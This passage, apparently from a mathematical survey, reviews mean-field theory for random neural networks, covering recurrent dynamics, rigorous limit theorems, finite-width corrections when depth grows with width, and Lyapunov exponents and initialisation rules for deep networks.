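where u and u′ are Gaussians with variance Δ(0) and covariance Δ(τ). This has the form of Newton's equation for a ball at position Δ that starts from rest and rolls in a potential. The shape of the potential depends on the starting point Δ(0), which the equation leaves undetermined.

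For σ_w < 1, the only solution is zero, and all activity dies out. For σ_w > 1, there are many solutions. Δ can stay constant, which describes a network at rest in a nonzero state, or oscillate forever, which describes a cycle. For one value of Δ(0), Δ decays to zero and stays there, which describes the chaotic state, where the network gradually loses all correlation with its past.

The transition at σ_w = 1 coincides with the edge of chaos of a feedforward tanh network without biases. Just above it, with σ_w = 1 + ε, expanding the equation to leading order in ε gives

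Δ(τ) ≈ ε / cosh(ετ/√3).

The chaos is therefore weaker and slower when the network is closer to the transition. At σ_w = 1.1, the pre-activations have a variance of only about 0.1, and their correlations fade over about 17 units of time.

Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, give the full derivation, which goes back to unpublished notes from 1988. They write the probability of a trajectory as an integral over all possible paths, with an auxiliary variable at each time to enforce the equation of motion. Averaging over the Gaussian weights couples the neurons to each other, but only through the population average

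C(t,s) = (1/n) Σ_i φ(z_i(t)) φ(z_i(s)).

Treating C as a separate variable decouples the neurons and leaves an integral of exp(−n𝓛), where 𝓛 depends on C and a companion variable. So far the calculation holds at any width. For large n, the point where 𝓛 is stationary dominates the integral, and the conditions for that point are the self-consistent equations above. Fluctuations around it give corrections in powers of 1/n.

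Crisanti and Sompolinsky choose among the many solutions above the transition by comparing two copies of the network with the same weights and checking whether small differences between them grow. The constant solution passes every stability test within a single copy but fails this one. The same method gives the largest Lyapunov exponent.

*Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural networks* (Zou and Huang, 2023) derives the same equations with the dynamical cavity method, which adds one neuron to a large network and calculates how the others respond. The paper also allows W_ij and W_ji to be correlated. When they are, the response of the other neurons feeds back to the new one, as it does in message passing.

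Both derivations are calculations rather than proofs. Crisanti and Sompolinsky also let n go to infinity before they let time go to infinity to reach the steady state. A real network has a fixed n and keeps running, so the two limits come in the opposite order.

### Which versions are theorems

The mathematical work began before the physics paper, in the early 1980s, when Stuart Geman and Chii-Ruey Hwang proved that linear networks converge to independent Gaussian processes. Geman conjectured the same kind of limit for nonlinear networks. *Universality in randomly connected neural networks* (Touboul, 2026) surveys later work on the conjecture.

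In the linear case one can see directly why reusing W does no harm over a fixed time. Faugeras, Soret and Tanré (2020), in *Asymptotic behavior of a network of neurons with random linear interactions*, start from the explicit solution, which contains the series

exp(Wt) z(0) = Σ_ℓ (t^ℓ/ℓ!) W^ℓ z(0).

They prove that any given neuron's components of Wz(0), W²z(0) and so on become independent Gaussians as n grows, with variances proportional to σ_w², σ_w⁴ and so on. Adding up the series gives the limiting signal size at time t:

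q(t) = q(0) e^(−2t) I₀(2σ_w t),

where I₀ is a modified Bessel function that grows roughly like an exponential. The signal therefore dies out for σ_w < 1 and explodes for σ_w > 1, in agreement with the transition found by the physicists. The weights only have to be independent, centred and bounded.

For nonlinear networks, most proofs use large deviations. They add random noise to every neuron and show that the probability of the distribution of trajectories across the network being far from the predicted one decays exponentially in n. Gérard Ben Arous and Alice Guionnet introduced this approach in the 1990s for spin glasses with Gaussian weights, whose interactions are linear. Moynot and Samuelides extended it in 2002 to sigmoid activation functions, in discrete time and for weights with Gaussian tails. Apart from the noise, their setting is the closest to recurrent networks used in practice.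 *Asymptotic description of stochastic neural networks. I* (Faugeras and MacLaurin, 2014) extended the approach to correlated weights.

*Large deviations for randomly connected neural networks* (2015) proves a full large deviation principle only up to a maximum time, which is proportional to the noise variance and shrinks as the weights get larger. A weaker version holds on every finite time interval and is enough to prove convergence.

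Touboul covers the previously missing case of nonlinear interactions in continuous time with non-Gaussian weights. The weights must be independent and sub-Gaussian, with tails that fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. For any fixed time T and tolerance, the probability that the distribution of trajectories differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance is at most C/log n.

| Theorem | Network | Weights | Time horizon | Error |
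|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | discrete steps, nonlinear | Gaussian | fixed number of steps | no rate |
| Ben Arous and Guionnet | continuous time, linear interactions, noise | Gaussian | fixed interval | large deviations |
| Moynot and Samuelides | discrete steps, nonlinear, noise | Gaussian tails | fixed number of steps | large deviations |
| Faugeras and colleagues | continuous time, linear, noise optional | bounded | fixed interval | no rate |
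| Touboul | continuous time, nonlinear, noise | sub-Gaussian | fixed interval | C/log n |
| Seleznova | discrete steps, linear | complex Gaussian | any number of steps | exact mean |

A bound of C/log n is very weak, because halving it requires squaring the width. Touboul's simulations suggest that the true error is far smaller. He simulated networks of up to 8,000 neurons for 20 units of time, much longer than their correlation time. With light-tailed weights, the networks were about as close to the predicted distribution as the same number of independent samples from it would have been. The error in the autocorrelation fell like 1/√n. Networks with log-normal weights, which no theorem covers, were almost as close at the largest width. Networks with power-law weights of finite variance also converged, though more slowly when the tails were heavy.

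Touboul's theorem also implies, by Markov's inequality, that in most sampled networks the population as a whole is probably close to the prediction. The corresponding statement for a particular neuron in a network with given weights is an open problem when the interactions are nonlinear, even if the weights are Gaussian.

### Can it supply the missing proof?

D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues placed their hopes in dynamical mean-field theory, which removes the assumption that weights are redrawn at every step. But the feedforward networks in their experiments have new weights in every layer anyway. Analyzing those networks requires a result for depths as large as the width, and the theory provides little at such depths so far. Touboul notes that every rigorous result in his survey holds on a fixed time interval, and that whether convergence is uniform in time is an open question. *Long-time dynamics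 and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) likewise calls the long-time validity of the dynamical mean-field theory of training an open problem.

Some recurrent networks probably follow the theory for much longer than linear ones. With a saturating activation function in the chaotic phase, inner products between states at different times fade instead of accumulating. In the erf example of the previous section, the correlation between two inputs levels off at about 1.9/√n, and the same calculation applies to the correlation between the states at two steps. After t steps, the share of the current state that lies in directions W has already acted on is then about 3.6t/n, which suggests that the conditioning argument could work for a number of steps proportional to n. This is an estimate, and a proof would have to control all the inner products at once.

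Structured matrices are a more serious obstacle, because with reused weights the prediction itself can be wrong. D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues simulated single-channel convolutions with new weights in each layer. If a recurrent network instead applies the same convolution at every step, the first step gives n linear equations for the n random weights, which generally determine the whole matrix.

If this network is linear with σ_w² = 1, the filter multiplies each frequency of the signal by a fixed random factor. The squared magnitude of that factor has mean 1, but its k-th power has mean k! in a wide network. The mean signal size is therefore 2 after two steps and 120 after five, where mean-field theory predicts 1, and increasing the width does not help. A nonlinearity reduces the error but does not remove it. In the tanh example on the edge of chaos, if the network starts from an independent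 state of the steady size, a similar calculation gives a signal size of about 1.3 after the second step instead of 0.76.

Other matrices that save computation seem to preserve the limit obtained with fully random weights. D'Inverno and Dong simulated reservoirs that reuse a product of three Fourier-like transforms and three diagonal matrices of random signs, and these converged to that limit. So did sparse reservoirs, in which most weights are zero, as long as the fraction of nonzero weights was above a threshold. A theorem for reused structured weights would need a condition that admits these matrices and excludes the convolution, and matching the variance of the weights is not enough.

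## What happens when depth grows together with width?

At the critical initialisation, mean-field theory describes a feedforward network well only while the depth L is small compared with the width n. If L is a fixed fraction of n, the signal size stays random however large the network is. This has been proved for ReLU networks with one input, and the limiting distribution is known explicitly. For tanh, a calculation to leading order in 1/n gives the same dependence on L/n. For general activation functions, the central limit theorem has been proved only for depths up to order (log n)^(1/3). Much of the gap between this depth and n comes from the method of proof, but some networks do deviate from the mean-field prediction after about log n layers.

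### Why the ratio L/n appears

Take a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, no biases and one input that gives the first pre-activations variance 1. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so the random covariance S passes from layer to layer as a plain product:

S(ℓ+1) = S(ℓ) · (1/n) Σ_j 2 max(0, G_j)²,

where the G_j are new independent standard Gaussians. The random factor has mean 1 and mean square 1 + 5/n, so after L hidden layers S has mean 1 and variance (1 + 5/n)^L − 1. The fourth cumulant of an output neuron is three times this variance, which gives the formula of Nica and Ortmann:

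κ₄ = 3[(1 + 5/n)^L − 1].

At n = 100 it is about 0.31 after two layers and 1.43 after eight. While L/n is small, the formula is close to 15L/n, so each layer adds about 15/n, and later layers do not remove it. Ten layers of 100 neurons give 1.89, and a hundred layers of 1,000 neurons give 1.94, so a tenfold increase in width does not reduce the value if the depth also grows tenfold.

Other networks can forget old fluctuations. Let v(ℓ) be the variance of S for one input. Hanin proves that, for a very general activation function,

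v(ℓ+1) = T/n + χ∥² v(ℓ) + O(1/n²).

Here T is the variance of σ_w²φ(z)² for a single Gaussian neuron, and χ∥, the slope of the signal-size recursion, is the factor by which a layer multiplies a small error in the signal size. Like the error bound for reservoirs, v levels off if χ∥ stays below 1 and grows exponentially if χ∥ is above 1. In the first case, it levels off at about T/(n(1 − χ∥²)). If χ∥ is 1, v grows in proportion to L/n.

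In the worked tanh example with σ_b² = 0.09, χ∥ is about 0.45, so the limiting variance is only about 1.25 times what a single layer contributes, even though the network is at the edge of chaos. The error in the correlation, however, does accumulate there. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two close inputs by a random factor with mean χ₁ = 1 and variance of order 1/n, so its relative variance after L layers is of order L/n. This explains why Tamai and colleagues found that the correlations in this example depend on L/n.

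Hanin's definition of criticality is stricter than χ₁ = 1, since it requires χ∥ = 1 as well. ReLU meets both conditions at σ_w² = 2 without biases. For tanh, only the end point of the edge-of-chaos curve qualifies, at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0. The signal size then decays slowly, following q(ℓ+1) ≈ q(ℓ) − 2q(ℓ)², so q(ℓ) ≈ 1/(2ℓ). In such a network a relative error in q shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/ℓ in layer ℓ, while the layer adds new noise of relative variance 2/n. If u(ℓ) is the relative variance of the signal size,

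u(ℓ+1) ≈ (1 − 2/ℓ) u(ℓ) + 2/n,

and the solution is u(ℓ) = 2ℓ/(3n). This is Hanin's constant for the whole class of tanh-like functions. A linear network, with nothing to pull errors back, has 2L/n, and ReLU has 5L/n. At equal width, a ReLU network therefore reaches a given level of fluctuation in about two-fifteenths of the depth that tanh needs.

Gradients fluctuate more than outputs. For tanh-like networks, Hanin finds that the derivative with respect to one input value has a corresponding relative variance of 8L/(3n), four times that of the output. Some randomly initialised networks of this kind will therefore have much larger or smaller gradients than others, although the average gradient is well behaved.

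### The expansion in powers of 1/n

Sho Yaida first derived the recursion for the fourth cumulant in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019). Roberts, Yaida and Hanin developed the method further in the book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). They write the probability density of the pre-activations as proportional to exp(−S), where S is a polynomial that physicists call the action. If S has only quadratic terms, the density is Gaussian. The first correction is a quartic term whose strength is of order 1/n. They calculate how that strength changes from layer to layer and drop all terms of higher order in 1/n. The calculations in both works have a physicist's level of rigour and do not bound the error from the dropped terms.

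Hanin proves such bounds at fixed depth. The cumulant of order 2k is at most of order n^(1−k), so the fourth is at most of order 1/n and the sixth at most of order 1/n². To leading order, the cumulant of order 2k in one layer depends only on cumulants of the same or lower order in the layer before, so one can solve for the fourth, use the result to solve for the sixth, and so on. For critical tanh-like networks, Hanin does this up to the eighth and finds that the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants, each divided by the appropriate power of the signal size, grow like L/n, (L/n)² and (L/n)³.

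The error terms determine how deep a network this covers. For the normalised cumulant of order 2k the result reads

C (L/n)^(k−1) (1 + O(1/L)) + O(n^(−k)),

and the constant in the last term may depend on L in an unspecified way. If that constant grows like L^k, the term is of order (L/n)^k and is negligible whenever L/n is small. If it grows faster, the formula fails sooner. The theorem thus takes the width to infinity first and looks at large depth afterwards. Hanin conjectures that the error is indeed of order (L/n)^k and that the output has a limiting distribution, depending only on L/n and the activation function, when both grow in proportion.

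For ReLU with one input, one can see directly what truncating the series costs. The table gives the fourth cumulant at n = 100.

| Hidden layers | Exact | First order in 1/n | Second order in 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 4.96 | 3.00 | 4.43 |
| 100 | 392 | 15 | 52 |

With L/n held fixed, the exact expression approaches 3(e^(5L/n) − 1), and the expansion in 1/n becomes the Taylor series of that exponential. The series converges, but the number of terms needed grows with 5L/n. At L = n, the first few terms fall far short of the sum. Nica and Ortmann see the same shortfall in simulated ReLU networks of width 64 with up to 32 layers. Their para-Gaussian density also fails before L reaches n. Its correction factor is smallest at x = √3, where it equals 1 − κ₄/4, so the density is negative there when κ₄ exceeds 4. At n = 100, the exact κ₄ exceeds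 4 from the 18th layer on.

A truncated series can also miss an effect entirely. In a linear network with σ_w² = 1, take two perpendicular inputs of signal size 1 and compare the squared output of one neuron on the first input with that of another neuron on the second. To first order in 1/n the two squares are uncorrelated. Nica and Ortmann's exact solution gives the covariance

⅓[(1 + 2/n)^L + 2(1 − 1/n)^L − 3],

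which is about (L/n)² when L/n is small. For 32 layers of 32 neurons it is about 1.6. A first-order calculation would report zero, and nothing in it would warn the reader.

### The log-normal limit for ReLU networks

In the ReLU example, S(L) is a product of L independent random factors, so ln S(L) is a sum of L independent terms, each with mean close to −5/(2n) and variance close to 5/n. When L and n grow together, the central limit theorem gives a Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where β = 5L/n, so the signal size is log-normal.

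*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves this for a fixed input direction, with an explicit error bound. The weights can have a non-Gaussian distribution, provided it is symmetric about zero, has all moments finite and gives no single value positive probability. Apart from its variance, this distribution affects β only through the first layer, by an amount of order 1/n. The theorem also covers the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, so the gradients of a ReLU network are log-normal too.

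The bound on the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions of the logarithm is of order (L/n²)^(1/5). When L = n, this is n^(−1/5), or about 0.25 at n = 1,000 before any constant factor, and the width must be 32 times larger to halve it. As with many of the fixed-depth theorems, the approximation is probably much more accurate than the bound implies.

With L = n, the mean of the signal size is still exactly 1, as mean-field theory predicts. The median is e^(−2.5), about 0.08, and only about 13 per cent of networks have a signal larger than the mean. A few networks with very large signals keep the mean at 1. With L = n/10, the median is 0.78, and the signal in a typical network differs from that by a factor of about two in either direction. For a single input, mean-field theory becomes exact only if β, and therefore L/n, goes to zero, which completely answers the question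 of how deep a network the theory can describe.

The order of the limits also matters. If the width goes to infinity first, ln S is zero at every depth and stays zero as the depth grows. If both grow in proportion, ln S keeps its variance of 5L/n. In this case, Hanin gives the distribution of one output neuron as that of a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one.

### A differential equation for the covariance matrix

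The same limit is trivial for the correlation c between two inputs. In an ordinary ReLU network at σ_w² = 2, c approaches 1 within a number of layers that does not depend on n, so by layer tn, for any t above zero, it has reached 1 in the limit. Li and colleagues simulated networks with 150 layers of 150 neurons and two inputs with an initial correlation of 0.3. The correlations approached 1 faster than mean-field theory predicts. Their explanation is that a chance fluctuation can move c close to 1, where the noise becomes too small to move it back.

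To obtain a limit that keeps the inputs apart, Li and colleagues make the activation function more nearly linear as the width grows. This technique, called shaping, had been introduced by other researchers to train very deep networks without normalisation layers. For ReLU-like functions in a network of width n, the slope is 1 + c₊/√n on the positive side and 1 + c₋/√n on the negative side, where c₊ and c₋ are constants. If c₊ = 0 and c₋ = −1, the slopes at width 150 are 1 and about 0.92. Li and colleagues also rescale the weights so that the expected signal size stays constant.

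The choice of √n follows from how changes add up across layers. Suppose each layer changes a quantity X by b/n on average and adds independent noise of standard deviation s/√n. After tn layers, the average changes add up to bt and the noise has variance s²t, neither of which depends on n. In the limit of large n, X follows the stochastic differential equation dX = b dt + s dB, where B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Both b and s may depend on the current value of X.

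Apply this to the correlation, with t = ℓ/n as the new measure of depth. The activation function is almost linear, so each layer in effect draws n pairs of Gaussians with correlation c and computes their sample correlation. By a classical result in statistics, the sample correlation has variance of about (1 − c²)²/n and falls short of c by about c(1 − c²)/(2n) on average. The remaining kink in the activation function adds a push towards 1 proportional to the square of the slope difference, which is again of order 1/n. Together these give the equation that Li and colleagues prove:

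dc = [ν(c) − ½c(1 − c²)] dt + (1 − c²) dB,

ν(c) = ((c₊ − c₋)²/(2π)) · (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c).

Only ν depends on the activation function. The other terms would be there in a linear network.

The limit stays random because wider layers each add less noise, but the number of layers grows in proportion to the width. If the depth is fixed instead, the noise disappears as the width grows. Taking the width to infinity first would leave only the deterministic equation dc = ν(c) dt. In the simulations at width and depth 150, this equation described the correlations poorly, while the stochastic equation matched both their median and their whole distribution at the last layer.

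Li and colleagues also show that √n is the only scale that works. If the slopes approach 1 more slowly than 1/√n, the kink dominates and the correlation jumps to 1 at once, as it does without shaping. If they approach 1 faster, ν disappears and the limit is that of a linear network. Even at the right scale, shaping only postpones the merging of the inputs to depths well beyond n, because near c = 1 the equation makes the typical value of 1 − c fall by a factor of e every n layers.

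For more than two inputs, the matrix of signal sizes and inner products follows a stochastic differential equation. The equations for single pairs of inputs do not determine the joint distribution of the outputs. The outputs are again a mixture of Gaussians, so a fixed kernel cannot describe such a network at any width. This description does not cover a layer that reuses its weights, because the next covariance then depends on more than the current one.

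Smooth activation functions have a similar limit if one replaces φ(x) with sφ(x/s), where s = a√n for a constant a, and φ is scaled so that φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) = 1. For one input, the signal size q then follows

dq = (¾φ″(0)² + φ‴(0)) · q(q − 1)/a² · dt + √2 q dB.

Li and colleagues prove that the signal size has a positive probability of becoming infinite at a finite t if and only if the bracket ¾φ″(0)² + φ‴(0) is positive. For tanh the bracket is −2, so the drift pulls large signals back. The convergence result for smooth functions is weaker than the one for ReLU-like functions, because it holds only until the covariance first leaves a bounded region.

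### A possible limit for ordinary tanh networks

This equation also seems relevant to Hanin's conjecture. Li and colleagues note that shaping a smooth activation function amounts to dividing the input by s, passing it through the unshaped network and multiplying the output by s. In a critical tanh network, signals shrink without shaping. Their size is about 1/(2ℓ) at layer ℓ, so after a number of layers proportional to n it is of order 1/n, the same scale that shaping sets from the start.

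Writing Q = nq and repeating the count of drift and noise for σ_w² = 1 exactly gives

dQ = −2Q² dt + √2 Q dB,

started from infinity at t = 0. The drift differs from the shaped version because the rescaled weights there have a variance slightly above 1. The excess is only of order 1/n, but n layers add it up to a finite effect.

For small t, the solution has relative variance 2t/3, which agrees with Hanin's constant. This suggests that the conjectured limit for tanh and one input is a Gaussian whose variance is random and follows this equation. The argument is heuristic, and a proof would have to control the early layers, where the signals are not yet small enough to treat the activation function as nearly linear.

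### The gap between (log n)^(1/3) and n

All these joint limits concern special activation functions or special settings. Celli's theorem in *Wide neural networks with general weights* asks for much less. Besides an activation function of bounded slope, it requires only that the high moments of the weights do not grow too quickly, which sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential weights satisfy, and that the biases are Gaussian with positive variance. For one input, if

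L ≤ ((½ − ε) log₂ n)^(1/3)

for some ε between 0 and ½, the distance between the output's distribution and its mean-field Gaussian is of order n^(−ε). Celli measures it both in the 1-Wasserstein distance and in the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. A similar theorem holds for several inputs in the convex distance, under the further condition that the average slope of the activation function does not shrink faster than exponentially with depth.

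Taken literally at finite width, the condition allows two hidden layers only if n exceeds 65,536, and three only if n exceeds about 10¹⁶. The cube root arises because the bound grows with depth like √(L/n) times 2 to a power of order L³. The proof controls high moments with a general inequality whose constant is of order 2^L, up to a factor of L. Passing the estimate through the layers raises this constant to a power of order L², which produces the exponent L³. Celli names this inequality as the main reason the general rate is worse than the rates in special cases.

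Those cases include linear and ReLU networks with Gaussian weights at their critical settings. Celli's introduction puts their errors at order L/n, while the detailed statements give √(L/n). For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, these expressions give 0.01 and 0.1, but both vanish when L/n does, so the range of depths is the same. For a single-input ReLU network, the log-normal limit shows that no theorem can extend this range. The restriction to (log n)^(1/3) is therefore an artefact of the proof in these cases. Non-Gaussian weights do not seem to be the obstacle either, since Hanin and Nica allow them at depths proportional to n.

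For the full class that the theorem covers, however, depths up to order n are out of reach for a reason that lies in the networks. Consider an activation function that returns zero between −1 and 1 and continues with slope 1 outside, so that φ(x) = x − 1 for x above 1 and x + 1 for x below −1. With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the signal-size recursion has a fixed point near q = 6.1, but an unstable one, at which χ∥ is about 1.37. If an input starts exactly there, mean-field theory predicts the same signal size in every layer. In a real network the first layers introduce an error of order 1/√n, and each later layer multiplies it by 1.37. The error is of order one after about

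ln n / (2 ln 1.37)

layers, or roughly 11 for n = 1,000. From then on, the signal dies out in some networks and grows without limit in others. A small bias variance, which the theorem requires, leaves the instability in place.

A theorem that covers every activation function of bounded slope, every choice of variances and every input therefore cannot hold beyond depths of order log n. For that class, the proof loses a cube root rather than a whole power of n. Getting closer to L/n → 0 requires excluding unstable signal sizes, for example by assuming that χ∥ is at most 1 at every layer. The leading-order recursion then suggests that the variance of S grows at most linearly with depth, but proving this for nonlinear networks in general would require bounds on the higher-order terms that are explicit in L.

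## What do Lyapunov exponents say about a network of fixed width and unlimited depth?

At a fixed width n, a small difference between two inputs grows or shrinks at a definite average rate per layer, called the largest Lyapunov exponent. The proof does not require n to be large. The exponent's sign determines whether a very deep network brings nearby inputs closer together or pushes them apart, as χ₁ does at infinite width. However, the exponent reliably describes a single network only when the depth is much greater than n, and nobody has a formula for it for most activation functions.

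### Depth as time

Each layer applies a random map to the pre-activations, and the maps are independent draws from one distribution. If the layer number plays the part of time, this is a random dynamical system. Send two nearby inputs through the same network and let δ(ℓ) be the vector of differences between their pre-activations. As long as the differences are small,

δ(ℓ+1) = W D(ℓ) δ(ℓ),

where D(ℓ) is the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(z_j(ℓ)). After L layers, the initial difference has passed through a product of L random matrices. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the limit

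λ = lim (1/L) ln( |δ(L)| / |δ(0)| ) as L → ∞.

Mean-field theory multiplies the squared distance by χ₁ in each layer, so at infinite width λ = ½ ln χ₁.

Furstenberg and Kesten proved in 1960 that such limits exist. Let A₁, A₂, … be independent random matrices with the same distribution, and let ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. If the expectation of max(0, ln‖A‖) is finite, then (1/L) ln‖A_L⋯A₁‖ converges to the same constant for almost every sequence of matrices. Gaussian weights meet this condition.

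The limit exists because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The expected logarithm of the norm over L + M layers is therefore at most the sum of the expected logarithms over L layers and over M layers, and any sequence with this property converges when divided by L. Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem extends the result from expectations to individual sequences of matrices. The argument works at any fixed width, even 2, because it averages over layers, whereas mean-field theory averages over the neurons in one layer.

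Oseledets's theorem of 1968 describes how vectors in individual directions grow. *Generalized Lyapunov exponents and aspects of the theory of deep learning* (Karlsson, 2022) states it for invertible matrices from a stationary ergodic sequence, meaning that the statistics do not change with depth and long-run averages equal expectations. The logarithms of the norms of the matrices and their inverses must also have finite expectations. Under these conditions, almost every sequence has a list of exponents and a nested family of subspaces. Vectors outside the first subspace grow at the largest rate, vectors in the first but outside the second grow at the second-largest rate, and so on. A difference in a random direction lies outside the first subspace with probability 1, so it grows at the largest rate.

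In a nonlinear network, the matrices are not independent, because D(ℓ) depends on the signal. For tanh with Gaussian weights and a positive bias variance, they still converge to an ergodic sequence. Whatever the signal was in earlier layers, the next pre-activations are Gaussian with a variance between σ_b² and σ_w² + σ_b². Their distributions under any two earlier signals therefore overlap by at least a fixed amount in every layer, so the influence of earlier signals fades with depth. The exponent thus exists at every width.

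If λ is negative, the signals from two inputs that start close enough together merge exponentially fast. If λ is positive, they separate until the difference is too large for the linear equation to describe. At unlimited depth, the sign of λ probably also affects inputs that start far apart, because a rare fluctuation can bring their signals close together, and the sign then determines whether they separate again. The proof without contraction could not control this case.

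### The linear network, solved exactly

We can calculate the exponent by hand for a linear network with σ_w² = 1 and no biases. Rotating a Gaussian matrix does not change its distribution, so |Wu|² has the same distribution for every unit vector u. The growth factors of successive layers are therefore independent, and the ordinary law of large numbers applies. *Impurity models and products of random matrices* (2016) presents this as a special case. In general, one must also average over the long-run distribution of directions, which is rarely known.

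The growth factor of the squared norm has mean 1, as mean-field theory predicts. Its average logarithm follows from a formula that Cohen and Newman (1984), in *The Stability of Large Random Matrices and Their Products*, proved:

E[ln(|Wu|²)] = ψ(n/2) + ln(2/n) ≈ −1/n,

where ψ is again the digamma function. The squared norm of a typical network therefore falls by a factor of about e^(−1/n) per layer, and λ is about −1/(2n).

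Caesar uses a simple example to explain why the mean differs from the typical value. If every layer multiplied the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean would stay the same. But in most networks the two factors would occur about equally often, so the squared distance would shrink by a factor of about 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 every two layers.

In the linear network with n = 100 and L = 1,000, the typical squared norm is about 0.00004 of its initial value. About half of the mean comes from roughly four networks in a million, in which the squared norm has grown more than 20,000-fold. An average over 1,000 simulated networks would almost certainly be far below 1.

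Generalised Lyapunov exponents describe all the moments at once. (Karlsson uses the same name for growth rates in abstract metric spaces.) Let Λ(k) be the growth rate per layer of the logarithm of E[|z|^(2k)]. In the linear network,

Λ(k) = ln[ (2/n)^k Γ(n/2 + k) / Γ(n/2) ] ≈ k(k − 1)/n,

where Γ is the gamma function. The slope of Λ at k = 0 is the typical rate, −1/n.

| Quantity | Growth per layer | After 1,000 layers of 100 neurons |
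|---|---|---|
| Typical squared norm | about e^(−1/n) | 0.00004 |
| Mean norm (k = ½) | about e^(−1/(4n)) | 0.08 |
| Mean squared norm (k = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean fourth power of the norm (k = 2) | 1 + 2/n | 400,000,000 |

Mean-field theory predicts 1 in every row, which is correct only for the mean squared norm. The weight variance that keeps the signal stable therefore depends on the quantity measured. It is about 1 + 1/n for the typical value and exactly 1 for the mean square.

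Cohen and Newman prove that the largest exponent for non-Gaussian weights of variance σ_w²/n tends to ln σ_w as the width grows, under a mild smoothness condition on the weight distribution. *Asymptotic Lyapunov exponents for large random matrices* (2016) extends the Gaussian limit to more general entries and gives an explicit rate of convergence. Cohen and Newman also treat α-stable weights with α below 2, for which the norm grows by a factor of order (n log n)^(1/α) per layer. Dividing the weights by n^(1/α) leaves a factor of order (log n)^(1/α), which is why Xie and colleagues found a critical weight scale that falls with width.

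The remaining exponents describe how inputs line up. Newman found all of them for real Gaussian matrices. In *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices*, Forrester (2012) knew of no other exact result for general n, except for diagonal matrices. In the linear network, the i-th exponent is ½[ψ((n − i + 1)/2) + ln(2/n)], so the growth factor e^(λ_i) is close to √(1 − i/n) when the network is wide. The density of these growth factors increases linearly over the interval from 0 to 1. *The Triangle Law for Lyapunov Exponents of Large Random Matrices* (Isopi and Newman, 1992) proved this law for matrices whose entries are independent, with finite fourth moments and a bounded density.

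The two largest exponents differ by about 1/(2n). The angle between two outputs shrinks at this rate, so 1 − c falls by a factor of e every n layers, as it does near c = 1 in the stochastic equation of Li and colleagues. Raising σ_w² adds the same amount to every exponent, which changes the size of the signals but not how fast they align.

### Leaky ReLU networks and Lyapunov initialisation

Leaky ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope α, for example 0.1. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) proves two limit theorems for leaky ReLU networks without biases, at any fixed width, as the depth L grows. With probability 1, the logarithm of the signal's norm, divided by L, converges to a constant λ. The difference between that logarithm and Lλ, divided by √L, approaches a Gaussian distribution. The theorems hold when the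 weights are independent, with finite variance and bounded densities that stay above some positive value near zero, or when the weight matrices are scaled random orthogonal matrices.

The proof separates the signal into a length and a direction. Leaky ReLU scales with its input, as ReLU does, so the growth in one layer depends on the signal's direction but not its length. The effect of the starting direction decays exponentially fast, so the growth rates of distant layers are almost independent. The classical theory for linear maps treats x and −x as the same direction, but this proof distinguishes them because leaky ReLU acts on them differently.

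For Gaussian weights, Kogler and colleagues give λ as an integral that a computer evaluates easily. For large n, it becomes

λ ≈ ½ ln(σ_w²(1 + α²)/2) − C/(4n), C = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/(1 + α²)².

He initialisation, the standard rule for this activation function, sets σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²), which preserves the mean squared norm. The first term is then zero, but the second is always negative. The exponents below are for α = 0.1.

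| Width | Exponent with He initialisation | Typical norm after 100 layers | Exponent with standard orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.822 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | −0.533 |
| 8 | −0.188 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.123 |
| 32 | −0.040 | 0.02 | −0.024 |
| 128 | −0.010 | 0.4 | −0.006 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | 0.9 | −0.001 |

Lyapunov initialisation chooses the weight variance that makes λ zero. This raises σ_w² from 1.98 to about 10.2 at width 2, but only to about 2.02 at width 128. The norm still fluctuates, because its logarithm follows a random walk with a spread of order √L. Kogler and colleagues therefore also propose drawing on the order of √L networks and keeping the one whose average output norm is closest to 1.

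They tested both versions on MNIST with 100 layers of 10 neurons. The new rules clearly beat the standard ones, mainly because more runs trained at all. Choosing among several draws helped in the first epochs but not later. In a second test, they trained networks with 60 layers of 2 neurons to fit a polynomial. With He initialisation the error stayed at about 3.2, the same as for a network that always outputs zero, while the best new rule reduced it to 0.10. These networks are far narrower than usual, and at width 1,024 the correction changes the norm by only about a tenth over 100 layers.

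The theorems concern the norm of one signal, but for Gaussian weights the same exponent applies to a small distance between two inputs. The slope of leaky ReLU depends only on the sign of the pre-activation, and by symmetry this sign is independent of the size of the difference at that neuron. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared distance and the squared norm by random factors with the same distribution. Setting λ to zero keeps the typical distance constant but, as in the linear network, does not stop the signals from aligning.

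The law of large numbers fails for ordinary ReLU, as Kogler and colleagues prove. With Gaussian weights and no biases, all n neurons of a layer have negative inputs with probability 2^(−n), and the signal is then zero from that layer on. This eventually happens in a network of unlimited depth, so the exponent is formally minus infinity. With 10 neurons per layer, it happens within 100 layers in about 9 per cent of networks. With 100 neurons, it would take about 10³⁰ layers, so the formal exponent is irrelevant in practice.

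In simulations of tanh networks by Kogler and colleagues, the logarithm of the signal's norm does not become Gaussian. Tanh saturates, so the norm cannot grow without limit. A small difference between two signals has no such limit, because it obeys a linear equation. Caesar treats the logarithm of its size as a random walk, with a drift calculated to order 1/n.

### Exponents at finite depth

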